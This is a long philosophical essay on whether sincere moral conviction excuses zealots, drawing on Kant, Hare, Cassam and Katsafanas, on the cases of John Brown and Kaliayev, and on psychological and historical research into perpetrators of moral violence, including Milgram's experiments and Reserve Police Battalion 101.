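Arpaly supports the fourth step with a comparison to mistakes about facts. Someone who poisons a friend by honest mistake, like Anne with the cyanide, is not to blame. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a friend vitamins, believing they are poison, deserves no praise.

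Johnson King accepts part of the conclusion. She thinks that Huck's concern for Jim may be a good motive, but that he does the right thing by accident, since he has no idea that it is right. She can still reject the first step, because on her approach a good motive can lead to a blameworthy act. Arpaly admits that benevolence can do this, as when a teacher tells a paternalistic lie to cheer up a student, but she replies that benevolence is only part of a fully good motive, which would never lead to a blameworthy act. In her view, a motive that included wanting to do right could lead to one, because a racist could then count racial purity as one more moral consideration.

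That is a good reason to think a perfect person would not need the motive, but a weaker reason to deny all credit to imperfect people who have it. The fourth step is also doubtful, because Faraci and Shoemaker's volunteers gave the racist from the island less blame for acting on his beliefs but more praise for acting against them.

### Kant's good will

Kant would not have given the highest kind of credit to either Huck's sympathy or the Nazi's sincerity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Courage and self-control can serve bad ends, and calmness makes a scoundrel more dangerous. A person with a good will makes every effort to do what the moral law requires, because the law requires it. Under that law, people must act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and must never treat anyone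 merely as a means.

Warm feelings are not enough, because they lead to the right act only by luck. Kant says that a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and, out of kindness, helps him carry it, though he may be helping a thief.

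Sincerity is not enough either. Diana will do whatever she believes is right, but Kant requires that the moral law really allow her principle. An inquisitor who burns a man to frighten a town uses him merely as a means, even if he feels strongly that it is his duty. Kant thought that ordinary people could tell right from wrong without special learning, so he left little room for honest mistakes, and he accused the inquisitor in his own example of failing to make sure that he was acting rightly. Kant was probably too optimistic. Arpaly points out that he himself considered masturbation a grave wrong. She thinks this was most likely because everyone around him believed it and he never heard anyone question it.

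In 1797 Kant published an essay denying that love of humanity gives anyone a right to lie. The writer Benjamin Constant had argued that nobody has a right to a truth that would harm others. Kant considers a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he is chasing, is hiding in your house. If you cannot avoid answering, Kant says, you must tell the truth. He argues that you owe truthfulness to everyone, because lies undermine the trust on which all contracts depend. You also cannot control the consequences of a lie. If you say that your friend has gone out, and he has in fact slipped out without your noticing, the murderer may leave, find him and kill him. Kant thinks you would then share responsibility for his death.

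Kant concluded that love of humanity cannot justify a lie, even one that might save a life. If he is right, it can hardly justify burning someone, but most readers find his conclusion about the lie appalling. Huck told much the same lie when he said the man on his raft was white. Someone who gave up his friend out of respect for the truth would be like a Huck who turned Jim in, and Bennett would reasonably tell him to let his sympathies correct his principle.

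### How much credit does a zealot deserve?

Suppose two inquisitors help to burn the same heretic. One longs to save the townspeople from hell. The other cares little about what happens to anyone, but he wants to do his duty and believes that this is it. The views of these philosophers imply roughly the following credit for their motives:

| | The one who wants to save souls | The one who wants to do his duty |
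|---|---|---|
| Smith | Some, for caring about people | None, and perhaps a vice |
| Arpaly | Some, but he cares too little about the heretic | None |
| Johnson King | Some | Some, if he has tried to find out what his duty is |
| Kant | Encouragement at most, not esteem | None, because his principle is wrong |

Bennett does not grade motives in this way, but he observes that rotten principles can be as hard to live up to as decent ones. A zealot's effort to follow his principles is therefore no evidence that they are good.

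The first inquisitor surely deserves some credit for caring about the townspeople. His mistake about hell is partly factual, and Harman also thinks that factual mistakes can excuse a false moral belief. But the inquisitor's concern for the townspeople does not explain why he gives so little weight to the heretic's agony.

Johnson King's verdict on the dutiful inquisitor seems the best one, mainly because she counts people as trying to act rightly only if they also try to find out what is right. Someone with this motive would stop as soon as he learned he was wrong, whereas a man who simply loves his cause might carry on. An inquisitor who refuses to hear the heretic's arguments in case they persuade him does not have this motive, even if he often talks about duty.

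## Can any test rule out the fanatic without ruling out the reformer?

The abolitionist John Brown would not listen to arguments against his plans either, but few people now doubt that his cause was just. He wanted to end slavery in the United States and had come to believe that only bloodshed would do it. In May 1856 he led a small band, including some of his sons, to Pottawatomie Creek in Kansas, where supporters and opponents of slavery were fighting over the territory. *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (Katsafanas, 2024) recounts how the men knocked on doors pretending to be lost travellers, dragged out five supporters of slavery, questioned them and hacked them to death with swords. Three of the dead belonged to one poor family, the Doyles, who owned no slaves. *Moral Extremism* (Case, 2020) notes that the men spared the youngest Doyle son, who was 16. Brown's band apparently hoped to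 frighten the other side, but they provoked more violence.

In October 1859 Brown raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, to start a slave uprising. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had warned him that troops would quickly surround him, and they did. Eighteen people died. The first was Heyward Shepherd, a free black man whom a raider shot in confusion. Virginia hanged Brown that December.

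The raid helped bring on the Civil War, which ended slavery. Case gives Brown limited credit for this, because he knew so little about what would follow. A successful uprising would probably have cost tens of thousands of lives, and a failed one might have led to massacres. After Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831, white mobs killed some 200 black people, many of whom had taken no part in it.

Brown makes it hard to say what is wrong with fanatics. A test based on unshakeable commitment can't separate them from reformers, because peaceful abolitionists had that commitment and so did Karl Sand, who murdered a playwright for the sake of German unity. Philosophers have therefore looked for another difference.

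### Would the zealot accept the same treatment?

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare based his ethics on a version of the Golden Rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says he thought moral judgements were universal prescriptions. In his view, anyone who sincerely says that people ought to do something is telling them, and himself, to do it, and must say the same about every situation with the same general features, whichever position he occupies in it.

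Suppose Ben has lent money to Ann and borrowed money from Carl, in a country where creditors can send debtors to prison. Ben can say that he is going to have Ann locked up without being inconsistent. But if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which Carl ought to have Ben locked up, and Ben probably won't want that. The argument works even if Ben owes nothing, because he must still prescribe that he be jailed in the imagined case where he is the debtor.

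Many zealots would fail this test, and so would most slaveholders, since few of them would have agreed to their own enslavement. But Hare saw that some people would pass. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagines a liberal asking a Nazi whether he would still want to exterminate the Jews if he found out that he was one. In Cassam's retelling in *Fanaticism* (2021), a fanatical Nazi would reply that he would then deserve to die. Hare calls such people fanatics because they put an ideal above everyone's interests, including their own.

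*Fanático moral* (Oliveira, 2021) explains how Hare tried to limit the problem that fanatics pose. Hare thought most fanatics were "impure", meaning that they reason badly, have their facts wrong or cannot really imagine being in their victims' place, and might change their minds if someone corrected these faults. "Pure" fanatics have none of these faults and keep their ideal anyway. Hare conceded that logic could not refute them, but he thought there were hardly any. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978) quotes his remark that people willing to suffer anything to prevent racial mixing "are surely very few". He thought pure fanatics did most of their harm by misleading others, so he hoped that teaching people how moral arguments work would protect them from being misled.

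Historians and psychologists would have to settle whether he was right about the numbers. But even if there were only one pure fanatic, that person would pass the test, just as a sincere inquisitor passes the sincerity test. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) traces the problem to Hare's sharp division between interests and ideals. The Golden Rule argument governs conflicts of interest, but in matters of ideals, people only have to do what their ideal requires. Berki, in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, doubts that the division is tenable. It does seem hard to apply to a father who wants his children to share his religion, since that is both something he wants and part of his ideal of a good life.

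Hare tried to do better in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that I cannot fully know what another person wants without wanting the same thing, just as strongly, for the case in which I am that person. A Nazi who fully understands a Jewish man's wish to live must therefore want not to be killed if he were that man. He then has to weigh this wish against his ideal, which counts as just one more preference. Once he has done this for everyone affected, he can prescribe only what best satisfies all their preferences, weighted by strength. Hare thus arrives at a form of utilitarianism.

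According to Oliveira, the Nazi then has to give up his ideal if the victims' preferences are stronger in total than the Nazis'. If the Nazis' preferences are stronger, he ought to carry on. Hare accepted the second result because he thought it would never happen.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because weak preferences add up. If a victim's wish to live has a strength of 1,000 and each neighbour's wish to be rid of him has a strength of 10, just over a hundred neighbours would outweigh him. Jews made up less than one per cent of Germany's population in 1933. Hare could reply that the real difference in strength was far greater, and that the preferences of relatives and foreigners count too. He may be right, but it would be horrible if the wrongness of the killing depended on that sum.

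Critics have also attacked the step from imagining a preference to sharing it. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a blog post, distinguishes "If I were in that situation, I would want this" from "I want this to happen if I am ever in that situation". Someone who imagines having racist preferences doesn't usually want anyone to satisfy them, even in the imagined case. He would hope to meet a wider range of people and change his mind. Similarly, the Nazi can imagine having the Jewish man's wish to live without wanting that wish to be satisfied. His view is monstrous but not self-contradictory. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, likewise denies that the logic of moral words leads to utilitarianism. Even Peter Singer, a utilitarian, concluded that analysing concepts was not enough.

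Hare's claim is more plausible about pain than about ideals. If someone says he has vividly imagined being tortured and feels no aversion to it, he probably hasn't imagined it very well. But a zealot can feel the aversion and still believe the victim deserves the pain.

Oliveira describes another way for the fanatic to escape the charge of inconsistency. In Oliveira's example, a people persuade their conquerors that slavery is unjust, then go on enslaving a weaker tribe. They are inconsistent unless they claim that it is simply a moral fact that they may enslave the tribe and nobody may enslave them. Hare denied that there were any moral facts, and Oliveira says it is up to the fanatic to show that there are. However, abolitionists also thought they had the truth on their side, so denying moral facts also rejects a belief that many reformers relied on.

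The two versions of Hare's test also apply to different things. The 1963 version tests whether a person can sincerely and consistently hold a moral opinion, so the Nazi's willingness to die helps show whether he is a hypocrite, but not whether he may kill. The later version applies to acts. Abolition would surely be right under it, because enslaved people wanted freedom more than their owners wanted slaves. The killings in Kansas would probably be wrong, given what followed. But these results come from adding up preferences, so it makes no difference whether Brown would have been willing to change places with the Doyles.

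### Is the ideal a bad one?

According to the British philosopher Quassim Cassam, fanatics have "unwarranted contempt" for other people's ideals and interests and trample on them in pursuit of "perverted", or morally objectionable, ideals. They reject almost any compromise and refuse to think critically about their ideals, which they wrongly regard as beyond doubt. They are also willing to sacrifice themselves and others.

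Cassam uses this account to defend the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison. The political scientist Joel Olson had called Garrison an admirable fanatic, arguing that zealotry is a political strategy of drawing a line between friends and enemies and pressing everyone in between to choose a side. Cassam replies that this makes Garrison a radical, not a fanatic. Garrison demanded immediate emancipation, but he was a pacifist who admitted doubts, invited others to change his mind and believed that even slaveholders had consciences he could reach. His refusal to moderate his demands was partly tactical, because anyone who met him halfway would have to concede more.

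Garrison's refusal to compromise on slavery was also reasonable. Cassam borrows the term "rotten compromise" from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who uses it for an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. People with principles refuse rotten compromises, but fanatics think every compromise is rotten.

This works well for Garrison, but he killed nobody. Brown is harder to classify. His ideal was good, so he was not a fanatic in Cassam's full sense, though Cassam allows a weaker sense that doesn't require a bad ideal. Cassam also notes that nobody had to respect a slaveholder's interest in owning people. But the Doyles owned no slaves, and Brown took their lives. His contempt for their interests seems unwarranted even though his ideal was not perverted.

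Katsafanas objects that Cassam's definition is stipulative. If two people think and behave in the same way, but one has a good cause and the other a bad one, it is not clear why only the second should count as a fanatic. We call people stubborn, obsessive or arrogant whatever their cause, and if only the causes differ, we can say that one of them is bad. Hare had already changed his mind on this point. In 1963 he wrote about fanatics with perverted ideals, but by 1981 he thought that people could be fanatical even about sound moral opinions.

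Katsafanas seems to be right about how people use the word. This matters because whether someone's ideals are good is not a reliable guide to whether their acts are permissible. Case gives the example of Prohibition in the United States, when the government required manufacturers to add poisons to industrial alcohol to stop people from drinking it. By some estimates, as many as 10,000 people died. After deaths in New York, Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League said that anyone who drank the alcohol was "a deliberate suicide". Wheeler wanted to end the misery that alcohol caused, which is a good ideal.

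An inquisitor's wish to save souls is not obviously perverted. Cassam could reply that an ideal includes a view about how people may pursue it, since he says that nobody can be a Nazi and oppose trampling on others. The inquisitor's ideal would then be salvation by burning heretics, which is certainly perverted. But this reply depends on already knowing that burning heretics is wrong. The inquisitor would deny that, just as defenders of slavery thought the abolitionists were the fanatics.

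A test can be correct even if it doesn't convince the fanatic, and the content of an ideal often matters a great deal. Suppose one crowd breaks into a jail to free a runaway slave and another breaks in to lynch a prisoner. Both crowds may be equally angry and certain, but their different aims make one act a rescue and the other a murder. Even a good aim, however, doesn't settle what a crowd may do to the jailer.

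### Is there something wrong with the person?

Paul Katsafanas, an American philosopher, thinks the problem lies in the fanatic's psychology. He notes that fanatics are deeply committed, certain and willing to make sacrifices, but so was Nelson Mandela, and so are many parents. He therefore distinguishes fanaticism from what he calls devotion. A devoted person has a commitment that no argument would dislodge, and tends to keep it that way. This can be harmless or even admirable, as when a mother's love for her son doesn't depend on the outcome of a debate.

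For Katsafanas, fanaticism is a pathological form of devotion. People are fanatical to the extent that they meet four conditions:

1. **Sacred values.** They hold at least one value that they will not give up for any amount of an ordinary good. They think it wrong even to consider most such trades, and arguments do not affect their commitment.
2. **Fragility of the self.** They need to treat the value as sacred in order to preserve their identity.
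3. **Fragility of the value.** They feel that its sacred status is under threat when other people do not widely accept it.
4. **Group identity.** They identify with a group whose members share the value.

Katsafanas thinks the harm comes from the two kinds of fragility, because they make ordinary disagreement look like an attack. A committed environmentalist can accept that other people devote their lives to different causes, but a fanatical one cannot. Similarly, a man may love his wife above everyone else without being a fanatic, but his love would begin to look pathological if he felt threatened whenever someone didn't agree that she was the best woman in the world. Katsafanas's example of a real fanatic is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Shortly before the attacks, Breivik distributed a 1,518-page manifesto about the threats he saw in Islam, feminism and multiculturalism.

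This account does not class Mandela as a fanatic, and it helps explain why some movements turn on their own doubters. It is less helpful in judging Brown. Katsafanas sees signs that Brown was a fanatic, though his argument does not depend on it. Many contemporaries called Brown mad or obsessed, and when asked whether he considered himself an instrument of Providence, he said he did. This is evidence that he was certain, as devoted people also are, but it does not show that he felt threatened by mere disagreement, and the threat to nearly four million enslaved people was real.

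Katsafanas's account may also fail to count some of the worst offenders as fanatics. An official who calmly plans to deport a minority, and does not care whether anyone shares his views, may not be fragile. Katsafanas accepts that people can be devoted to reprehensible ideals, so he could fairly call this man devoted and condemn him for his ideals. But then a test for fanaticism will not identify everyone who commits atrocities for an ideal.

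Case describes a broader vice he calls moral extremism. Extremists care so intensely about a moral conviction that they cannot or will not consider competing moral concerns, or evidence that might lead them to qualify it. They need not have a fragile identity. Case borrows an image from Aquinas, who said that the faster a blind horse runs, the more heavily it falls. This fits both Wheeler and Brown's response to Douglass.

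Case compares Brown with John Quincy Adams, a former president who came to oppose slavery late in life. In 1841 Adams persuaded the Supreme Court to free the Africans who had rebelled aboard the slave ship *Amistad*. But he could not bring himself to see every slaveholder he knew as a thief of human beings. Case thinks this was inconsistent, but also that a more righteous man might have argued less well before the Court. Case does not know whether it is better to have too much conviction, like Brown, or too little, like Adams, and suggests that a society may do best with a few of each.

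The philosopher Heather Battaly disagrees that fanaticism is always a vice. As Katsafanas quotes her, fanatics are people whose passion for, attention to and pursuit of something are all obsessive and crowd out other things they strongly want. They can be fanatics about birdwatching, the New York Yankees or the abolition of slavery. Battaly thinks this trait can be a virtue in two ways. It is an "effects virtue" when it does more good than harm. It is a "liberatory virtue" if the person is aware of oppression, wants to resist it, and wants progress towards liberation and "the future flourishing of all". Some abolitionists met both standards. She does not claim that fanaticism is a virtue of character in the traditional sense, which would require the trait itself to include good motives and values.

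Katsafanas objects that a starving person desperate for food would count as a fanatic on this definition. He agrees that fanaticism sometimes has good effects, but says the same is true of paranoia. Devoted abolitionists could have fought slavery just as hard without the intolerance, and fanatics who start by fighting oppression may end up as oppressors, as in the French Revolution. Battaly could reply that fanatics sometimes achieve things that devoted people cannot, but Katsafanas says this would need a substantial argument. Harpers Ferry is a doubtful example. A more sensible man would have taken Douglass's advice not to go, but the raid itself failed, and it helped to end slavery only through a war that Brown did not plan.

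*Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory* (2025) suggests another reply to views like Battaly's. Circumstances may change which acts are right without changing which traits are virtues. The existence of slavery could then have justified acts that would be wrong in better times, such as helping people break the law, without making obsession a virtue.

These accounts are about character, so none of them can settle whether a particular act is permissible. Suppose two abolitionists row a fugitive across the Ohio River. One is calm and tolerant, and the other hates anyone who doubts the cause, but they both do the right thing. Killing an innocent ferryman for his boat would have been wrong for either of them, even though one is devoted and not fanatical.

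### Does the zealot limit the harm and share the cost?

The French writer Albert Camus drew attention to what a zealot refuses to do. His play *The Just Assassins* (1949) is about Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who killed Grand Duke Sergei, the tsar's uncle, in Moscow in February 1905. In the play, Kaliayev waits with a bomb for the duke's carriage but lets it pass when he sees the duke's young niece and nephew inside, as the real Kaliayev did.

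In the play, Kaliayev's comrade Stepan is furious that he spared two children, and says that thousands of Russian children will go on starving for years because of it. Kaliayev answers that killing children is dishonourable, and that he will not add to the injustice around him for a future justice he cannot be sure of. He hears another tyranny in what Stepan says. Two days later, Kaliayev kills the duke when the children are not there. He then refuses a pardon, because he thinks he would be a murderer if he did not die for killing the duke.

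In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus admired Kaliayev and his comrades for seeing violence as both necessary and inexcusable. His account suggests testing whether zealots refuse to harm certain people even when their cause seems to require it, and whether they accept for themselves what they inflict on others.

The first part is more useful. Stepan reasons like an inquisitor who thinks that saving a thousand souls justifies any number of burnings. Kaliayev can refuse to kill the children without proving that their deaths would fail to end the famine, because they have done nothing to anyone. His reasoning differs from the doctrine of double effect, which would treat the children's deaths as a side effect and the duke's as intended. Kaliayev gives more weight to what a person has done than to whether he intends to kill that person. Aquinas would have told him that he had no authority to kill even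 the duke.

Camus complicates Kaliayev's position by having the duke's widow visit him in prison. She tells him that the niece he spared is a hard-hearted girl who is afraid to touch the poor, whereas the duke liked peasants and drank with them. In the real assassination, the bomb also fatally wounded the duke's coachman, so even an assassin as scrupulous as Kaliayev harmed someone besides the man he held responsible.

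A self-imposed limit also depends on the judgment of the person who sets it. Himmler told his officers that they had remained decent, so a man can keep his own rules and still commit mass murder. Brown's men spared a 16-year-old boy after killing his father and two older brothers. Sparing him because of his youth was better than killing him too, but it did not make the others guilty.

The second part of the test, sharing the sacrifice, does little to separate fanatics from reformers. Cassam counts willingness to sacrifice oneself as part of fanaticism, and calls someone who tramples on others without it a bully rather than a fanatic. Hare's Nazi would accept his own death. Karl Sand passes both parts as well as Kaliayev does, since he attacked only the man he blamed and expected to die for it.

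The requirement also condemns people who seem to have done nothing wrong. A prisoner who kills a guard to escape from a death camp and lives to be ninety does not owe anyone his life in return. An assassin's death also gives nothing back to the victim. In the play, the widow wants Kaliayev to live and repent, but he refuses.

Still, Kaliayev's rule has some merit. If everyone who killed for a movement had to die for it, the movement would soon run out of killers, whereas an official who signs death warrants can go on doing it for years. Willingness to die is also good evidence of sincerity. On the morning he was hanged, Brown wrote that he was certain only blood would purge "the crimes of this guilty land", and nobody can reasonably doubt that he meant it. But whether he was permitted to kill the Doyles depended on what they had done, what they were about to do, and whether killing them would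 protect anyone, and his willingness to die could not change any of these.

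## Do people who commit atrocities believe they are doing right?

Few killers prove their sincerity as clearly as John Brown did. One such person is enough to support the zealot objection. But if nearly everyone else who kills in the name of an ideal is lying about believing in it, the sincerity test would approve far fewer atrocities than its critics suggest. Psychologists and historians disagree about how many perpetrators think they are doing right, and about whether that belief motivates them.

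### Is morality the motive or the excuse?

In *Why are people violent?*, the opening chapter of *Virtuous Violence*, the American social scientists Fiske and Rai (2014) argue that most violence has moral motives. Their examples include revenge, wife-beating, the torture of enemies, honour killing and genocide. They condemn most of this violence, but think that the people who commit it usually feel entitled or obliged to do so.

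Fiske and Rai use "moral" very broadly. In *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, they explain that violent people are trying to make a relationship what they think it ought to be. A father who beats his son for answering back has a moral motive in this sense if he wants to restore the respect he thinks sons owe their fathers. A reviewer in Times Higher Education reports that they even count a bank robber who fires his gun to raise his standing with his peers or get even with a rival. Hardly anyone would call that robber a zealot, so even if Fiske and Rai are right about most violence, it doesn't follow that most violent people think they are improving the world. Fiske and Rai also admit, in *The dénouement*, that the available data cannot show what proportion of violence is moral even in their sense.

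In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) argues that people normally keep to their moral standards because they expect to feel guilty if they don't, but that they have many ways of avoiding that guilt. They call dead civilians "collateral damage", compare what they do with something worse, hold their superiors responsible, or tell themselves that the victims are less than human or brought it on themselves. They can also tell themselves that the harm serves a worthy purpose. Bandura points out that armies turn recruits into fighters by persuading them that killing is right in this case, not by changing their personalities or moral standards.

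The two theories overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Bandura thinks that people usually justify a harmful act to themselves before they do it, and that a high purpose can make them proud of it. A man who has done this may be sincere when he kills, and so pass the sincerity test as first stated. The stricter version requires him to act *because of* the belief. He fails it if he kills because he has orders or wants the victim's house, and the noble purpose only quiets his conscience.

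Killers will talk about duty and justice on either theory, so their talk cannot settle the matter. But the theories lead us to expect roughly different things in other situations:

| Situation | If morality is mainly an excuse | If morality is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| The killer comes to see his victims as less human | He finds it easier to harm them | It makes little difference |
| Someone offers him money or safety to give up the fight | He accepts if the offer is good enough | He refuses, and may be insulted |
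| He can leave without punishment | He leaves | He stays |

### Seeing victims as less than human

Rai and two colleagues tested the first of these predictions in five experiments in 2017. They reasoned that someone who wants to punish a person needs a victim who can understand what is happening and suffer from it. According to the summary in Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, dehumanizing the victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, as when a robber shoots someone for his money, but no more willing to harm people they thought deserved it. FORRT's replication database entry, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, from 2024, which succeeded.

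Critics objected that the experiments defined dehumanization too narrowly. In *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham answered that they had deliberately studied one precise thing, the failure to see that victims have thoughts and feelings. More recent work has looked at people who say outright that a group is less than human. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier research on 128,022 people with surveys of another 3,773 in connection with conflicts in the United States, Ukraine, the Middle East and India. People who dehumanized a group were more likely to support violence against it, even after the researchers controlled for dislike of the group. An experiment with 753 Americans suggested that dehumanization can also cause such support.

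Landry and colleagues think this is compatible with moral violence, though it seems to support Bandura. Someone who sees a group as depraved and incapable of change may conclude, as Himmler did, that he has a duty to destroy it. It is also unclear how much denying victims' humanity contributes to violence. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reports six studies of attitudes to criminals, in which people's willingness to punish depended on how bad they thought the criminals' characters were. So we cannot tell which theory fits perpetrators from how they describe their victims.

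### Offering money for a sacred cause

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond when offered something in return for compromising on their cause. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed compromise over issues such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return, but some ruled it out however much their people would gain. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

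The researchers then described an imaginary peace deal. In one version for the students, Palestinians would get a state but would have to recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel. In each experiment, a third of the participants considered only the basic deal. Another third considered the deal with an added material benefit, which for the students was a billion dollars a year from Israel for ten years. For the rest, the other side instead gave up something it held sacred or made a symbolic gesture. In the students' version, Israel would apologise for the wrongs done to Palestinians and recognise their right to a state.

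When the deal included a material benefit, people who were not absolutists became less hostile, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among the refugees, for example, it roughly halved the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack. It did not make absolutists more confident that the deal would work, so they don't seem to have been calculating what they would gain.

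This is good evidence that many people's attachment to a cause is not a cover for self-interest. But the money they refused was imaginary, and Ginges and colleagues mention earlier laboratory experiments, mostly on North American students, in which people were quite willing to give up supposedly sacred values if offered enough in return. The absolutists also reported only how they felt about violence by their own side, not whether they thought it was right, and someone can sincerely believe that Jerusalem is not for sale and still doubt that it is right to blow up a bus.

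### Moral conviction and support for violence

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, reviews her two decades of research on attitudes that people hold as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. In one experiment, people read about a defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. They thought his death was fairer after a trial when they were unsure whether he was guilty, but equally fair either way when they were convinced he was.

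These people were judging someone else's killing, whereas studies of what people with strong moral convictions do themselves usually involve milder behaviour. In another experiment that Skitka describes, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions. Stealing it could not change the decision, so the thefts probably show a loss of respect for rules rather than a minor form of violence for a noble end. Strong convictions can also make people kinder. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about it did more volunteer work for refugees.

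In *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018), Mooijman, Hoover and three colleagues used a computer model to identify moral language in 18 million tweets from the weeks of the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray. There were nearly twice as many moral tweets on days with violent protests as on days with none, but no clear increase on days with peaceful protests. More moral tweets over four hours also predicted more arrests in the next hour. However, arrests predicted later moral tweets too, so people may partly have been reacting to the violence. The researchers call the result suggestive. In separate experiments, people were more willing to accept violent protest over an issue they saw as moral, depending on how much they believed others shared their view.

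A recent review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), concludes that conviction can lead to vigilantism and violence as well as to benevolent action. But conviction alone is not enough to cause violence. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a nationally representative American survey, fewer than 4 per cent of the supporters of any party thought political violence in general was usually or always justified, although many more Americans than that have moral convictions about politics.

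In *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026) report six online studies of American Democrats, Republicans, Muslims, environmentalists and supporters of Black Lives Matter. They distinguished people who can balance a cause with the rest of their lives from people who feel compelled to pursue it and stake their self-worth on it. The second, obsessive group was more likely to support political violence. Surprisingly, when shown pictures of heroes and villains, they also tended to identify more with the villains than other people did.

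Bélanger and colleagues think that supporters of violence have changed their minds about who the villains are, rather than that they know they are doing wrong. In the last study, environmentalists who identified with the villains tended to call the villains' acts justified and the heroes' acts harmful. That would fit sincere zealots, but the evidence is weak because average identification with villains was only between 1.2 and 1.8 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4. In the one experiment that manipulated people's identity directly, volunteers who wrote a story in which they harmed someone and came across as "truly evil" averaged 2.19 on a seven-point scale of support for violence, compared with 1.77 for those who wrote about having lunch. If imagining oneself as evil makes violence more acceptable, the belief that one is doing right can hardly be the whole explanation for supporting it.

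### What Milgram's volunteers thought they were doing

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter in the room instructed them to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but in the best-known version about two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram thought they had handed over responsibility to the experimenter, which is one of the devices on Bandura's list.

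Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *Happy to have been of service*, proposed that Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the research. Their evidence was the volunteers' replies to a questionnaire Milgram had sent them afterwards, which are kept in his archive at Yale. According to The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity*, 44 per cent were "very glad" to have taken part, and one hoped that his efforts had been "somewhat useful". The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that the researchers concluded that such people know what they are doing and "believe it to be right".

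But Milgram had already told the volunteers that the shocks were fake and that they had contributed to important science. Being told this would make it easy for them to feel glad that they had served a good cause.

*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a study by two other researchers, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who listened to 91 interviews recorded immediately after the experiment. Of the 46 volunteers who had gone to the end, 72 per cent said at least once that they hadn't thought the other man was really being harmed. Just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 used the word "science" or "scientific".

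Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accept that few volunteers mentioned a commitment to science and that many said they trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. They argue that this is consistent with their theory. It may be, since people often trust someone because they share his aims, but people also trust pilots and dentists without feeling committed to aviation or dentistry.

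The interviews don't reliably show what the volunteers were thinking either. The interviewer was the man who had just been giving them instructions, and one volunteer told him, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". That could be an honest report of what he had thought during the experiment or an excuse he had just come up with. If it was honest, he was mistaken about the facts, like Anne with the cyanide, and was not a zealot. Gibson warns in *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities* against treating anything in the Milgram archive as the plain truth about what happened.

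### Historians on Nazi perpetrators

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), a history of Reserve Police Battalion 101, describes a case close to the last situation in the table, in which a killer is free to leave. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. At the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them in tears that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He reminded them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the shooting could step out.

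About a dozen men opted out before the shooting began. Others dropped out later or found ways to avoid shooting, but most of those assigned to shoot kept going, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Lawyers and historians have found no case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians.

If the men had killed only because they were ordered to, more of them should have left when Trapp let them. Browning doesn't think they stayed because they believed the killing was right. Many found it sickening, but they didn't want to look like cowards or leave an unpleasant job to their comrades. Most of those who stopped said they were too weak to go on, not that the shooting was wrong. Careers mattered too, especially for the younger officers. One lieutenant who refused to take part explained that he had a good business at home and didn't need promotion.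 Browning accepts that years of propaganda had made it easier for the men to regard Jews as outsiders to whom they owed nothing, but he gives more weight to conformity.

Loyalty to one's comrades is a moral motive by Fiske and Rai's definition, but a man who shoots a child to avoid letting his friends down need not believe that the child's death improves the world.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the records of the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought the men killed willingly because, like most Germans of the time, they hated Jews and believed Jews deserved to die. Most historians consider this too sweeping, partly because it implies that ordinary Germans in 1933 were already willing to commit murder and needed only permission.

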